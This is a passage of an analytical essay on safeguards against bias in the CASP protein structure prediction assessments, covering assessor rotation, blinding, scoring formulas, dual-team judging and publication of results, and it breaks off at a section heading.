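Researchers have studied compulsory rotation more closely in accounting, where a company pays outside accountants, called auditors, to check its accounts. Lawmakers worry that auditors who keep the same client for many years will become too close to its managers, so some countries make companies change auditors after a fixed time.

Italy requires listed companies to change their audit firm after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of companies' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The new firms also spent more hours than usual on their first audit. Both findings fit the idea that a newcomer needs time to learn.

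Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found a benefit from rotation in China, where the partners who sign the audit must change after five years but the firm may stay. Auditors made companies correct their accounts before publication more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner has a good reason to be careful, knowing that a successor will soon look through the files.

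Two studies that measure quality differently aren't enough to show which kind of rotation is better. But CASP is more like the Chinese case than the Italian one, because the Prediction Center keeps the data, the programs and the standard scores while the assessors change. CASP also needs rotation less than accounting does, since its competitors don't hire or pay the assessors.

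## Hiding competitors' names from the assessors

While the assessors work, CASP identifies each competing group to them only by a number. Belsom, Schneider and colleagues (2016), in *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*, call CASP "double blind" because the predictors don't know the measured structures and the assessors don't know who made the predictions.

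### From number to name

The procedure in the seventh round, in 2006, went roughly like this:

1. Each group registered with the Prediction Center.
2. The Prediction Center collected the models, calculated the standard scores and gave both to the assessors without the groups' names.
3. The assessors analyzed the models and ranked the groups.
4. After the season closed, the assessment teams met the organizers and presented their results to one another.
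5. Only then did the assessors learn the names.

Moult and colleagues write that CASP had always done this, "to avoid ranking bias". Assessors show their ranking to a room of colleagues before they learn which group is which, so they can't quietly move a friend's group up afterward.

The assessors have to learn the competitors' names before the conference, because they help choose the speakers and have to explain which methods worked. In the 2026 CASP calendar, predictors' descriptions of their methods were due online only in late October, as judging was ending, and speaker invitations were due in November. Assessors can therefore rank the predictions without knowing who made them, but they have to know the names for much of their explanation of the results.

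CASP still seems to hide competitors' names from the assessors. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the assessors of the 2024 round as evaluating performance "blindly". The description of the 2026 round does not mention hidden names, though there is no sign that CASP has dropped the practice. CASP could easily add a sentence to the rules saying whether names are hidden.

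### Who holds the key

Somebody has to match the groups' numbers to their names before CASP can publish the results. The Prediction Center can do this because groups register there, and the organizers can too. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024) describes two occasions when the organizers used this knowledge. A few months before the 2018 conference, they suggested to David Jones, a consultant to DeepMind, that the team should come because it had done so well. In 2020, again a few months before the conference, Moult phoned John Jumper to tell him how well his group had done. The assessors were due to work until October that year, so Jumper may have heard this before they officially knew which group was his.

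The person with the list of names should not also rank the groups. If one person did both jobs, hiding the names would depend entirely on that person's self-control. If different people do the two jobs, an assessor can favor a particular group only after recognizing it or learning its name from someone else.

CASP does not completely separate organizing from assessing. The organizers attend the meeting where the assessors present their anonymous rankings, and can ask questions or suggest further analysis while knowing whose results are being shown. The organizer Andriy Kryshtafovych, who works at the university that houses the Prediction Center, is also a co-author of at least four of the assessors' papers on the 2020 round. He may have contributed only calculations, and the papers appeared long after the names were revealed. But readers can't tell from a list of authors whether someone who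 knew the names helped decide the ranking.

One of the assessors' other duties conflicts with blinding. Under CASP's registration rules, they help the organizers check whether several entries from the same people really differ, so they must know which entries belong together. They could do this check after presenting their rankings, or the organizers could tell them which numbered entries come from the same people without naming those people.

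### How assessors can recognize a competitor

A group's name would often reveal who runs it. CASP's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* lists the automatic servers in the 2026 round, including "GuijunLab-Complex" and at least four whose names begin with "DASLAB". The DASLAB servers probably belong to Rhiju Das, who assessed RNA predictions with Eric Westhof in 2024. Westhof is assessing RNA again in 2026. If these servers entered the RNA category, he is assessing his former co-assessor's work, and it helps that he sees only numbers in place of the groups' names.

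An assessor who tried could probably identify the servers. The same public list shows how many models each server has submitted for each target, so an assessor could look for a numbered group that missed the same targets. In 2020 the organizers also published the servers' models soon after each target closed (CASP, 2020). Hiding the names therefore protects better against unconscious favoritism than against deliberate cheating.

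Assessors may also recognize a method without trying. Lupas and colleagues report that for one target in 2020, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted as their best answer the model made by tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, some with slight changes. An assessor who recognized the model as tFold's would still not know which of the 12 groups had submitted it.

Text may be harder to disguise than protein models. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, two gastroenterologists rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The researchers had replaced the chatbots' names with codes and removed logos and timestamps, but they could not rule out that the doctors recognized some chatbots by their wording or list formatting.

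### Group 427

The best-known failure of CASP's blinding came in 2020. Early that summer, an assessor emailed Moult a model that looked remarkably good. Moult was impressed but thought it was a one-off. Then more emails arrived about other models from the same group, number 427.

The assessors did not officially know that group 427 was DeepMind, but its results made this easy to guess. DeepMind had come first in 2018, and this group was even further ahead. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that other groups beat it on only four targets. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, says in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*: "I had guessed it was AlphaFold. Most people had." He doesn't say when he guessed.

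Guessing the name did not show whether the results were genuine. At the August meeting where Nick Grishin raised the possibility of cheating, Lupas's team offered as a test the receptor whose structure it had failed to solve for almost a decade. The team had good X-ray data, but such data lack part of the information needed to work out a structure. Crystallographers can fill the gap with a model of the protein, a method called molecular replacement, but this usually fails if the model is too far from the real shape. The outcome therefore depended on the X-ray data and not on what the assessors thought of group 427.

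The organizers seem to have made an exception to their timetable for this test, since 31 July was supposed to be the last day for releasing ordinary targets. Other groups received the receptor too, so the assessors could compare group 427 with its rivals. Group 427's model scored about 80 on GDT_TS, and the next best scored about 55. Lupas said that his team got the structure from group 427's model in half an hour. The other groups' models mostly had the right overall arrangement but too many local errors to be much use for molecular replacement.

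There were other cases like the receptor. *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14* (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, 2020) lists three structures that were solved with AlphaFold2's models. Lupas's team tried molecular replacement with these models for 30 targets. Daniel Rigden's group, which was assessing another category, did the same for all 30 and also tried the 20 best models from other groups for the three newly solved structures.

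These checks were good evidence against cheating, and they would have worked equally well if everybody had known the group's name. Hiding the name may still have helped, because assessors who knew from the start that the models came from DeepMind might have trusted the company's reputation and not asked for a harder test. Assessors might also have been too quick to suspect fraud if they knew the models came from an unknown laboratory.

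The failure of the blinding is very unlikely to have affected who came first, because group 427's lead was so large. Lupas and his fellow assessors also kept the scoring formula from 2018 and added only one measure, which left little room to favor anyone. In general, a group whose results stand out enough to identify it has the least to gain from an assessor who favors it. Hiding names matters more when groups have similar scores, because an assessor's slight preference could reverse their order.

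Recognizing a group could still affect how assessors interpret its results. In 2020, when a very good model disagreed with the measured structure, they had to consider which was wrong. Rigden examined seven targets for which the best models differed from the measurement in small regions. Of the 105 amino acids in these regions, 64 lay close to a neighboring molecule in the crystal, which suggests that the crystal had bent the protein and that the models may have been nearer to its natural shape. The argument is reasonable and other scientists can check the count, but an assessor who believes that a model comes from the best group in the world may be more inclined to conclude that the measurement is wrong.

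### Evidence from clinical trials

CASP does not seem to have compared assessors who know competitors' names with assessors who don't, so nobody knows how much hiding the names changes its rankings. Medical researchers have made a similar comparison. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same outcome, but only one of them knows which treatment each patient received.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, covers 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in which the assessors made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had improved. Assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 percent on average. For example, if half of the untreated patients stay ill and blinded assessors judge that 44 percent of the treated patients do, unblinded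 assessors with the average bias would put the treated figure at about 33 percent.

The average is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 57 percent. The trials also varied widely, and in some the unblinded assessors were less favorable. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that blinded and unblinded assessors usually agreed, and that the bias came from different verdicts on a few patients. CASP assessors who knew the names could therefore judge most models as blinded assessors would and still rank two similar groups differently.

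A second review by the same team, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), looked at trials in which assessors rated patients on a scale. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68 percent, though the confidence interval ran from 14 to 230 percent.

A larger study by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, who included Hróbjartsson, found no such bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with other trials of similar treatments that didn't, and the results were about the same on average. But trials differ in many ways besides blinding, and these differences could have hidden a bias. The two earlier reviews are better evidence on this point because they compared judgements of the same patients, although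 trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors are rare and may not be typical.

The percentages do not apply to CASP. Doctors who run a trial often hope that the treatment works, whereas CASP's assessors have no entry of their own in the category. Their bias is more likely to come from friendship, rivalry or the expectation that a famous laboratory will do well. I expect this to have a smaller effect, but no measurement confirms it.

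Blinding should help most where assessors use their own judgement. A model's GDT_TS, which a computer calculates by comparing the model with the measured structure, is the same whoever made the model. Names can influence an assessor who compares two models by eye, chooses which measures to use or decides how much a mistake matters. The 2012 review did not find that the bias was larger for more subjective outcomes, but most of its trials had subjective outcomes, so it could not test this well.

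CASP could at least measure how often its blinding fails. *Effects of a structured physical activity intervention on mental health* reports a trial of exercise for Chinese students in which the assessors were asked at the end to guess each participant's group. They were right 34.2 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. CASP's organizers could ask assessors to write down, just before the names are revealed, which laboratory they think is behind each top-ranked group number. In 2020 most assessors would apparently have identified group 427 correctly, but nobody knows how well they would have identified the groups ranked below it.

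## Dividing the calculation of scores from their judgement

Calculating a GDT_TS score takes no judgement, so CASP has the Prediction Center calculate it along with the other standard scores. The Center puts the results on a password-protected site for the assessors, who decide how much each measure should count and when to inspect the predicted models directly.

The scores need interpreting because a single score can rank the worse of two models higher. *New prediction categories in CASP15* compares two models of a small RNA molecule from the 2022 round. The first had all the standard base pairs right (the pairings that hold an RNA helix together), but its atoms were typically 9.9 ångströms from their measured positions. The second missed 7 percent of the standard pairs and so had a lower base-pair score, but its atoms were typically off by only 2.25 ångströms and it was a much better model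 overall.

CASP still receives far too many models to inspect one by one, as it did in the fourth round. In 2024, 87 groups submitted about 13,600 models in the main phase of the protein complex category, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

### How the Center's share of the work grew

The growth of the RNA category shows why the Center took over the scoring of the 2022 pilot categories. By 2024, the number of RNA targets had risen from 12 to 35, and the amount of data had grown fivefold. The table is based on *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*.

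| What groups had to predict | Who calculated the scores in 2022 | Who calculated them in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA structures | Assessors | Prediction Center |
| Positions of ligands | Assessors | Prediction Center |
| Several shapes of one molecule | Assessors | Prediction Center; assessors combined the scores |
| How strongly ligands bind | Not yet included | Assessors |
| Range of positions of two linked protein domains | Not yet included | Assessors |
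| Water and ions around an RNA molecule | Not yet included | Assessors |

The assessors thus still did the calculations themselves for the newest problems. The RNA assessors, for example, compared predictions of water and ions with cryo-EM data using tools they had developed themselves.

The assessors also helped decide what the Center calculated. Before the 2024 round, the organizers and assessors dropped measures that were too coarse for current models or that assessors had rarely used in the previous three rounds, which cut the number of evaluation tools from more than 30 to 20. The RNA assessors asked for variants of two standard scores, and the Center added them.

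Much of the calculation now runs on OpenStructure, software that Torsten Schwede, one of CASP's organizers, helped to develop. This gives an organizer some influence over the scores, but outsiders can check the software because the Center uses only programs that are free online or available from their authors.

Even a standard calculation requires someone to make choices. The 2022 version of one ligand score did not properly penalize models for contacts that don't exist in the real structure, so the 2024 round used a corrected version.

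Zhang and colleagues found a bigger problem with the scoring of protein complexes. OpenStructure matches each chain in the measured structure to one chain in the model and ignores any chains left over. This works well if the model has the right number of chains, but in a new part of the 2024 round, predictors had to work out how many copies of each protein the complex contained. If the real complex is one copy of protein A attached to one copy of protein B, a predictor who doesn't know how they fit together could submit a model with several A–B pairs, each arranged differently, and the program would score only the best one.

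The assessors therefore wrote a different procedure for these targets. For each pair of touching chains in the measured structure, it finds the most similar pair in the model. Then it finds the most similar measured pair for each pair in the model. The model's score is the lower of the two averages, so wrong extra pairs now lower the score.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring of antibodies bound to their targets. The contacts between an antibody's own chains are large and easy to predict, so a model could score well while putting the antibody in the wrong place. The assessors counted only the contacts between the antibody and the molecule it binds.

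### What assessors added in 2006

In the seventh round, the Center supplied GDT_TS, a stricter version with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and a measure of whether each amino acid was in the right place in the chain. Three of the assessors added to these measures, as Moult and colleagues describe.

Randy Read added his test of whether models could help solve crystal structures by molecular replacement, and Schwede added his hydrogen-bond score. Schwede also compared models with what a predictor could have got from the single most similar known structure. This comparison shows how much the predictor's method contributed.

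Neil Clarke studied the standard score, GDT_TS, by ranking models of the hardest proteins both by score and by eye and showing where the two rankings differed. He also worked out how far down the GDT_TS list an assessor has to look to avoid missing the best models. Later assessors can use this result to decide how many models to inspect.

Read's idea gradually became a standard score. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* ranked groups in 2020 by reLLG, which estimates from a model's coordinates how useful the model would be for solving a crystal structure. Two years later, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, added reLLG to the main formula for single proteins and gave it the same weight as the stricter version of GDT_TS, partly because it overlapped only modestly with the existing measures. In 2024 reLLG was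 again one of the three measures with the most weight.

In 2022, the models of two RNA-protein complexes were too poor for the standard scores to rank them usefully. Das, Kretsch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15*, therefore checked which parts of the RNA touched which proteins and then looked at the best models by eye. Models from the Yang laboratory stood out when ranked only by the distance between predicted and measured RNA atoms. But Kiharalab and LCBio did better on the contacts between RNA and protein, which the assessors considered important for these targets.

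### Choosing weights after seeing the results

Assessors usually rank groups by a weighted sum of standardized scores. A standardized score is the number of standard deviations by which a group did better or worse than average.

Suppose that group A has standardized scores of 1.2 for overall shape and 0.2 for fine detail, and group B has 0.5 and 0.8. If shape counts for 70 percent and detail for 30 percent, A gets 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.90 and B gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. If the weights are reversed, B wins by 0.71 to 0.50. A comes first whenever shape counts for more than about 46 percent. Either weighting is easy to defend, so an assessor who has already seen the scores can in effect choose the winner by choosing the weights.

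Hiding the predictors' names makes it harder for an assessor to choose a scoring formula that favors a friend, but the assessor may still prefer the one that produces the clearest winner or the most interesting story.

Assessors do make some of these choices after seeing the results. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains that its weights came partly from earlier rounds and partly from the assessors' own judgement. The assessors also tried two ways of treating bad predictions. One counted any below-average score as zero, and the other let bad or missing predictions lower a group's total. They preferred the second because it separated the groups better. This was a good reason, since most groups now predict most single proteins well and consistency distinguishes them, but the assessors had to look at the scores to know which method separated the groups better.

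In that category the weights hardly affected the ranking. The assessors used nine measures, most of which rise and fall together, so setting any one weight to zero left the top groups largely the same. The exception was the MolProbity score, which measures whether a model's geometry is physically plausible without comparing it with the measured structure. The winning groups often did poorly on it, and giving it much more weight would have changed the ranking considerably. The assessors kept its weight at one sixteenth so that it would not dominate. This favored the winners, but it seems right for a test of how closely models match real proteins.

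The choice of which predictions to count can affect a ranking more than the weights do. In the 2024 assessment of complexes, MULTICOM_AI came first in the main phase, but Kiharalab came first in the official ranking, which the assessors based on all three phases of the round to emphasize the new challenges. Kiharalab fell in the ranking when they counted only the model each group had named as its best, instead of the best of its five. Zhang and colleagues point out that the differences between the top three groups in the official ranking were not statistically significant.

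In a more extreme example from 2022, Simpkin and colleagues ranked ShanghaiTech 31st by total standardized score, which rewards doing well on many targets, but fourth by how often it produced the best model of any group. A biologist who wants a reliable method should look at the first ranking, but a researcher looking for new ideas may learn more from the second.

### Applying the old criteria as well

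CASP guards against convenient weights by requiring assessors to also apply the previous round's criteria where possible. Simpkin and colleagues did this after adding reLLG and found very similar results at the top, so the winner didn't depend on the new measure.

The comparison would also have revealed a formula that put an unexpected group first. Readers could not have told from it which formula was better, but they would have known that the result depended on the choice of formula.

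This safeguard doesn't work for new categories, which have no earlier criteria, or for parts of the assessment where CASP has changed what it asks for. In 2022, for example, predictors had to state the expected accuracy of their models on a different scale, so the assessors had to change how they calculated that part of the formula.

The formula for scoring RNA predictions changed between its first two rounds. In 2022, Das and colleagues gave two thirds of the weight to overall shape, a quarter to local accuracy and a twelfth to avoiding clashes, where atoms are placed impossibly close together. They did not expect any group to get the fine details right, so they wanted to reward those that found the right fold. For the 2024 round, *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) gave 60 percent to overall shape and 40 percent to a single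 measure of local accuracy.

Kretsch and colleagues simplified the formula for technical reasons. One of the old local measures did not suit contacts between RNA and protein, and the remaining one now penalized clashes by itself. They also tried other ways of scoring, such as using the raw values of a single measure, and the same five groups still ranked highest.

CASP publishes the individual scores, so outsiders can try other weights too. For example, one of the competing groups later analysed the 2024 predictions in *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, which took its general scores from the official results.

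A stronger safeguard would be for assessors to publish their main formula before they see any models and to label any later changes. They could still add measures, but readers would know which ranking used the original formula.

### The case for fully automatic scoring

The organizers of CAFASP, a test of automatic prediction servers that started in 1998 and used CASP's targets, wanted programs to do all of the evaluation by rules fixed in advance. Under such rules, nobody can adjust the weights after seeing the results, and anyone with the program can repeat the calculation. Competitors also know beforehand how they will be scored. At CASP in 2022, ranking the RNA groups by clashes alone gave a different order from the other measures, and Das and colleagues suspect that this was partly because nobody had told the predictors that clashes would count.

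But competitors who know the formula can build their methods around it. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* says that the developers of ModFOLDdock, a program that estimates the accuracy of protein complex models, tuned it to target scores based on formulas from CASP's assessors. This is fine if the formula measures what users need. But if it has a loophole, like the one for extra chains that Zhang and colleagues closed, competitors may exploit it unintentionally.

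The RNA assessors found a loophole of this kind in 2022, when they compared models directly with cryo-EM maps, the three-dimensional images from which laboratories build their structures. Some bad models scored well because their atoms were squeezed into a small space where the map was dense. Group 238 benefited most. The assessors tried combining several measures into one formula but found none that worked for all models, so they excluded models whose overall shape was too far from the measured structure. A program with fixed rules would have ranked group 238 far too high unless someone noticed the problem.

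Apart from group 238, the overall ranking was the same with and without the bad models. Automatic scoring got nearly everything right, but a person had to catch the one serious mistake.

Fixed rules also contain judgements, which somebody made earlier. CAPRI has used the same measures since it began, and its team classes each model of a complex as high quality, medium, acceptable or incorrect. In the joint round with CASP in 2014, CAPRI's ranking in *Prediction of homoprotein and heteroprotein complexes by protein docking and template‐based modeling* put the Seok group first. That group had at least an acceptable model for 15 of the 25 targets, and at least a medium one for 14. The Huang group came second, with at least an acceptable model for 16 targets and at least a medium one for 13. Ranking first by the number of targets with at least an acceptable model would have reversed the order,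 though competitors could at least expect the rule beforehand.

Fully automatic scoring makes most sense for problems the field understands well, such as single proteins, where the measures largely agree and people have had decades to find the loopholes. It is riskier in new categories, where even the assessors don't yet know how a score can go wrong. CASP's practice of letting assessors try measures for a round before the Center takes them over is consistent with this.

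### Two teams judging the same predictions

In some categories, CASP has a second team judge the predictions. This shows how much the results depend on who judges and which measures they choose.

For protein complexes, the second team is CAPRI's permanent team. Of the 40 complexes in the 2024 round, 31 were also CAPRI targets. CAPRI mainly assesses the interface, the region where the molecules touch, while CASP's assessors also scored the shape of the whole complex.

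Scoring interfaces and scoring overall structure can lead to different judgements of the same model. One 2024 target, which was not part of CAPRI, was a complex of two human proteins, LRRK2 and 14-3-3. Two groups from the Yang laboratory modeled only the part of LRRK2 near 14-3-3. Their interfaces were much better than anyone else's, but their scores for overall structure were below average because most of LRRK2 was missing. The kozakovvajda group also did well on interfaces but not on overall structure across the 2024 targets. An assessment like CAPRI's would probably rank such groups higher than CASP's did.

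Even within CASP, the choice of measure can affect which group ranks highest. In the organizers' overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues name Yang-Server as the best single group on complexes by a score for interface contacts. But the assessors' official ranking, which combined several measures, put Kiharalab and the MULTICOM groups at the top.

CASP and CAPRI present their assessments separately. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, for example, gives CAPRI's rankings for 37 targets from 2022 and refers readers to another paper for CASP's evaluation. For the 2026 round, CAPRI says the two teams will meet to discuss how to publish their results.

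The 2022 RNA assessment is the best test of whether two teams judging the same predictions agree. CASP's list of assessors includes only Rhiju Das for RNA that year, but Eric Westhof and Zhichao Miao from RNA-Puzzles, an older series of blind tests for RNA, also judged the predictions. The two teams worked separately and compared their results at a meeting in October 2022.

The RNA-Puzzles team relied mainly on the average distance between predicted and measured atoms, along with measures of base pairing. It gave a group three points for each best model, two for each second-best and one for each third-best. Das's team instead used the weighted sum described above, and also ranked the groups by how well their models fitted the cryo-EM maps.

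| Place | RNA-Puzzles team | Das's team | Das's team, using cryo-EM maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIchemy_RNA2 | AIchemy_RNA2 | AIchemy_RNA2 |
| 2 | Chen | Chen | Chen |
| 3 | RNAPolis and GeneSilico (tied) | RNAPolis | GeneSilico |
| 4 | – | GeneSilico | RNAPolis |

The agreement on the four leaders is impressive, but they were far ahead, with the other groups' totals about half as large in the RNA-Puzzles count. Below them, where scores were closer, the rankings were less consistent. Yang-Server, for example, was in a middle band just behind the top four when the RNA-Puzzles team looked only at atomic distances, but ninth in the other team's ranking.

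Both teams used scores for base pairing and compared the models with the same laboratory structures, so an error in one of those structures could have misled both. Comparing the models with the maps helps guard against this because it uses the experimental data more directly, but this comparison covered only the six RNA targets that laboratories had measured by cryo-EM without a protein attached.

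The main scientific finding was that none of the top four groups had used deep learning. Having two teams mattered most for this finding, because the RNA-Puzzles team identified the same leaders with main measures it had not borrowed from CASP. Two years after AlphaFold2, many people would have expected the opposite result, and without this agreement some might have blamed it on a scoring method borrowed from proteins.

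In 2024, CASP again had two teams assess RNA, one led by Westhof and the other by Das and Rachael Kretsch. Kretsch and colleagues ranked Vfold clearly first. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention both assessments in their overview but don't compare the rankings. CASP could routinely make this comparison with almost no extra work, since both teams have already done their assessments, and readers would see which places in the ranking depend on which team did the assessment.

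## Publishing all results and the assessors' analyses

Readers can check an assessor's ranking only if they can see the predictions and scores behind it. CASP publishes all of these in stages, and different people control each stage.

### From submission to journal

The table follows CASP's plan for the 2026 round, except for the last row, which is an estimate based on how long the CASP16 papers took.

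| What becomes public | When | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors' models | Some during the season, all shortly before the conference | Prediction Center |
| Descriptions of methods | Late October 2026 | Predictors write them, CASP posts them |
| Numerical scores | 29 November 2026 | Prediction Center |
| Conference talks | From 30 November 2026 | Assessors give their own and help choose the other speakers |
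| Assessors' papers | During 2027, with the full issue around the end of the year | Assessors and the journal |

The Protein Structure Prediction Center at Davis was already updating its public folders of CASP17 models in May 2026. These early models probably came from automatic servers. In 2020, CASP also released server models early.

CASP17 collected predictors' method descriptions in early September, more than two months before the scores were due. They therefore had to explain what they had done before they officially knew how well it had worked, which makes it harder to invent a flattering explanation afterward.

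At the conference, the assessors speak first. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP16 Meeting Program* (2024) scheduled 70 minutes for the assessors of protein structures, then 15 minutes for each of five predictors, so the audience heard the official ranking before any competitor's account of it. One of the assessors, Nick Grishin, then chaired the evening's discussion.

For CASP17, the organizers planned to invite the groups with the most accurate models and those with the most interesting methods to speak. They also asked participants to nominate abstracts for a session on methods, so competitors have some say in who speaks, but not in the rankings.

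Some of the successful predictors also describe their methods in the journal issue, and assessors can influence these papers too. Alisia Fadini presented the assessment of accuracy estimates with Randy Read in 2024. She is also first author on *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025), which gives detailed results for several leading methods and discusses their strengths and limitations. CASP's description of the round includes no provision for competitors to edit or delay the assessors' papers, whereas some AI developers may redact reports by outside evaluators.

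The drawback is that the assessors' analyses take time to appear. The journal issue on CASP16 is dated 13 months after the conference, although some of its papers came out sooner. In the meantime, people read the automatic tables. In spvincent's forum thread *CASP results*, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit linked to the automatic ranking during the 2018 conference. They warned players that the official results would come only at the end of the meeting, and that the slides usually appeared before the paper.

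### Anonymous entries

CASP hides all names from the assessors during judging, and it has also let some groups stay unnamed in the published results. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP anonymous participation policy* (2018) set the rules for the thirteenth round. The organizers allowed anonymity to encourage newcomers and the testing of new methods, and they reviewed each group's application for it. An approved group wrote two descriptions of its method: a regular abstract, which CASP would normally keep private, and one for publication that left out anything that could identify the group.

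CASP named the top performers in each category, even if they had registered anonymously. A group also gave up its anonymity if it described its CASP performance in a publication. The organizers would take the publication as permission to disclose the group's results, so that readers could compare its account with the actual scores.

A newcomer could therefore do badly without embarrassment, but could not safely publish a paper that reported only its successful predictions. The policy was less clear about laboratories with two entries. It allowed the same people to register one named and one anonymous group, within CASP's limit on multiple entries. If the named group did well and the anonymous one did badly, readers might never learn that the laboratory had entered twice. The organizers would know, but the policy let them disclose only "that group's results", which may not have covered the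 other entry. The policy also didn't define a top performer or make clear whether a press release counted as a publication.

The organizers may have dropped this policy, or they may still grant anonymity to people who ask. The policy's page is still online, but CASP17's main page and registration instructions do not mention anonymous groups. All participants must submit abstracts for publication, and the main page lists no exception for anonymous ones.

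### Several entries from one laboratory

The limit on multiple entries is still in force. Under CASP's registration instructions, a laboratory that wants a second ordinary entry must register the first one and then write to the organizers explaining why it needs another. CASP cancels extra entries that it has not approved in advance and can disqualify approved ones later.

Without a limit, a laboratory could improve its best result just by entering more often. Suppose it submits N entries that are all equally good, and that luck moves each entry's score up or down independently, following a bell curve. The chance that all N entries have an error below x is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single entry does. The average error of the best entry is then

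∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The second column of the table gives this average in standard deviations of the random error. The third gives the chance that the laboratory's best entry beats a single entry from an equally good rival. This chance is N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 entries is equally likely to come first.

| Number of entries | Average advantage of the best one | Chance of beating an equally good rival |
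|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few extra entries, so a limit has to be low to do much good.

How much this matters in CASP depends on the size of the random error. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *TS Analysis* ranks 110 entries from the 2024 round by adding up their standardized GDT_TS scores on up to 74 protein domains. As an illustration, if luck typically moved an entry's score on each domain by half a standard deviation, it would typically move the total by 0.5 × √74, or about 4.3 points. The highest-scoring of five equally good entries would then gain about 5 points from luck. In one version of the ranking, 5 points separated fifth place from eighteenth.

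The real advantage is probably smaller, because entries from one laboratory share much of their method and tend to fail on the same proteins. A correlation of 0.75 between their random errors would halve the advantage.

CASP fairly often approves extra entries from the same laboratory. In the same version of the 2024 ranking, the first three places went to Yang-Server, Yang and Yang-Multimer, all from Jianyi Yang's laboratory. Luck probably does not explain this, since a lucky entry would more likely rank well above the laboratory's others. Five entries with MULTICOM in their names came 4th, 11th, 19th, 22nd and 29th. A reader who heard only about the fourth place would think better of the laboratory than one who saw all five results, though the entries may have differed in quality as well as in luck.

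CASP publishes every entry, so readers can make this comparison, which they cannot do on an AI leaderboard that lets a company test several versions privately and publish the result of only one.

The same problem exists within a single entry, because groups can submit up to five models per target. The results site can rank groups by the model they marked as their first choice or by the best of the five. Ranking by first choice gives a group no credit if one of its other models happens to score better.

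### Recalculating the rankings

Visitors to the results site can change the ranking without doing any calculations. They can switch between GDT_TS and the assessors' formula, look at easy, medium and hard domains separately, and limit the ranking to servers.

The organizer Krzysztof Fidelis, posting as kfidelis in *Discussion* (2018), explained which of the assessors' choices are subjective, including how severely to penalize a bad prediction. His example is a method that scores one standard deviation above average on four targets and four standard deviations below average on a fifth. Its average score is zero, so it looks mediocre. Assessors have therefore often raised very low scores to a minimum of either –2 or 0. The method would then average 0.4 with a minimum of –2, or 0.8 with a minimum of 0.

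In 2024, Yang-Server came first with either minimum, but the Wallner group came 6th when the minimum was 0 and 28th when it was –2. Wallner had submitted models for all 74 domains, so its lower rank was due to bad predictions rather than missing ones.

The choice between adding up scores and averaging them mattered a great deal in the fourth round, and it can also produce misleading rankings. In 2024, the entry with the highest average score, colabfold_foldseek, had predicted only one domain.

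A reader who disagrees with the assessors on such points can therefore show how much the disagreement matters. The assessors of proteins and complexes in 2024 made this easier by publishing their ranking programs in a code repository, *CASP16 (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction Round XVI)*. They used a different procedure for each category, and each assessor checked both procedures. The scores are available from the repository only on request, but the Prediction Center publishes its own scores.

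Researchers can also reanalyze old rounds. In 2019 the Protein Structure Prediction Center recalculated the results of the first nine rounds with newer programs for comparing structures.

Competitors have used the data too. After the eighth round, in 2008, Liam McGuffin's group at the University of Reading posted its own ranking, *CASP8 results TS1 123 targets*, based on the average of GDT_TS, TM-score and MaxSub. The group's own program, ModFOLDclust, came first with 80.246 points, just ahead of Zhang-Server with 79.946.

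This is partly the self-assessment problem again. ModFOLDclust was ahead of Zhang-Server on all three measures, so the choice of measure did not decide the order. But ModFOLDclust had not competed in that category. It is a program for judging models, not building them, and the group credited it with the models it had ranked highest. The group disclosed that the program had not taken part and printed its own methods in bold, so readers could see what it had done. An unofficial ranking by a competitor is useful if readers treat it as a competitor's argument, and they can test it when the data are public.

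Other people use the results to answer questions that the official ranking leaves open. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) wrote *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* for biologists who want to know what the methods can do for them. They concluded that predicted backbones of single proteins had barely any room left to improve, but that local details and the effects of mutations were still difficult. Both had been assessors in earlier rounds, so they knew the data well. Their preprint came out in June 2025, about six months before the journal issue's date.

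### Competitors' announcements

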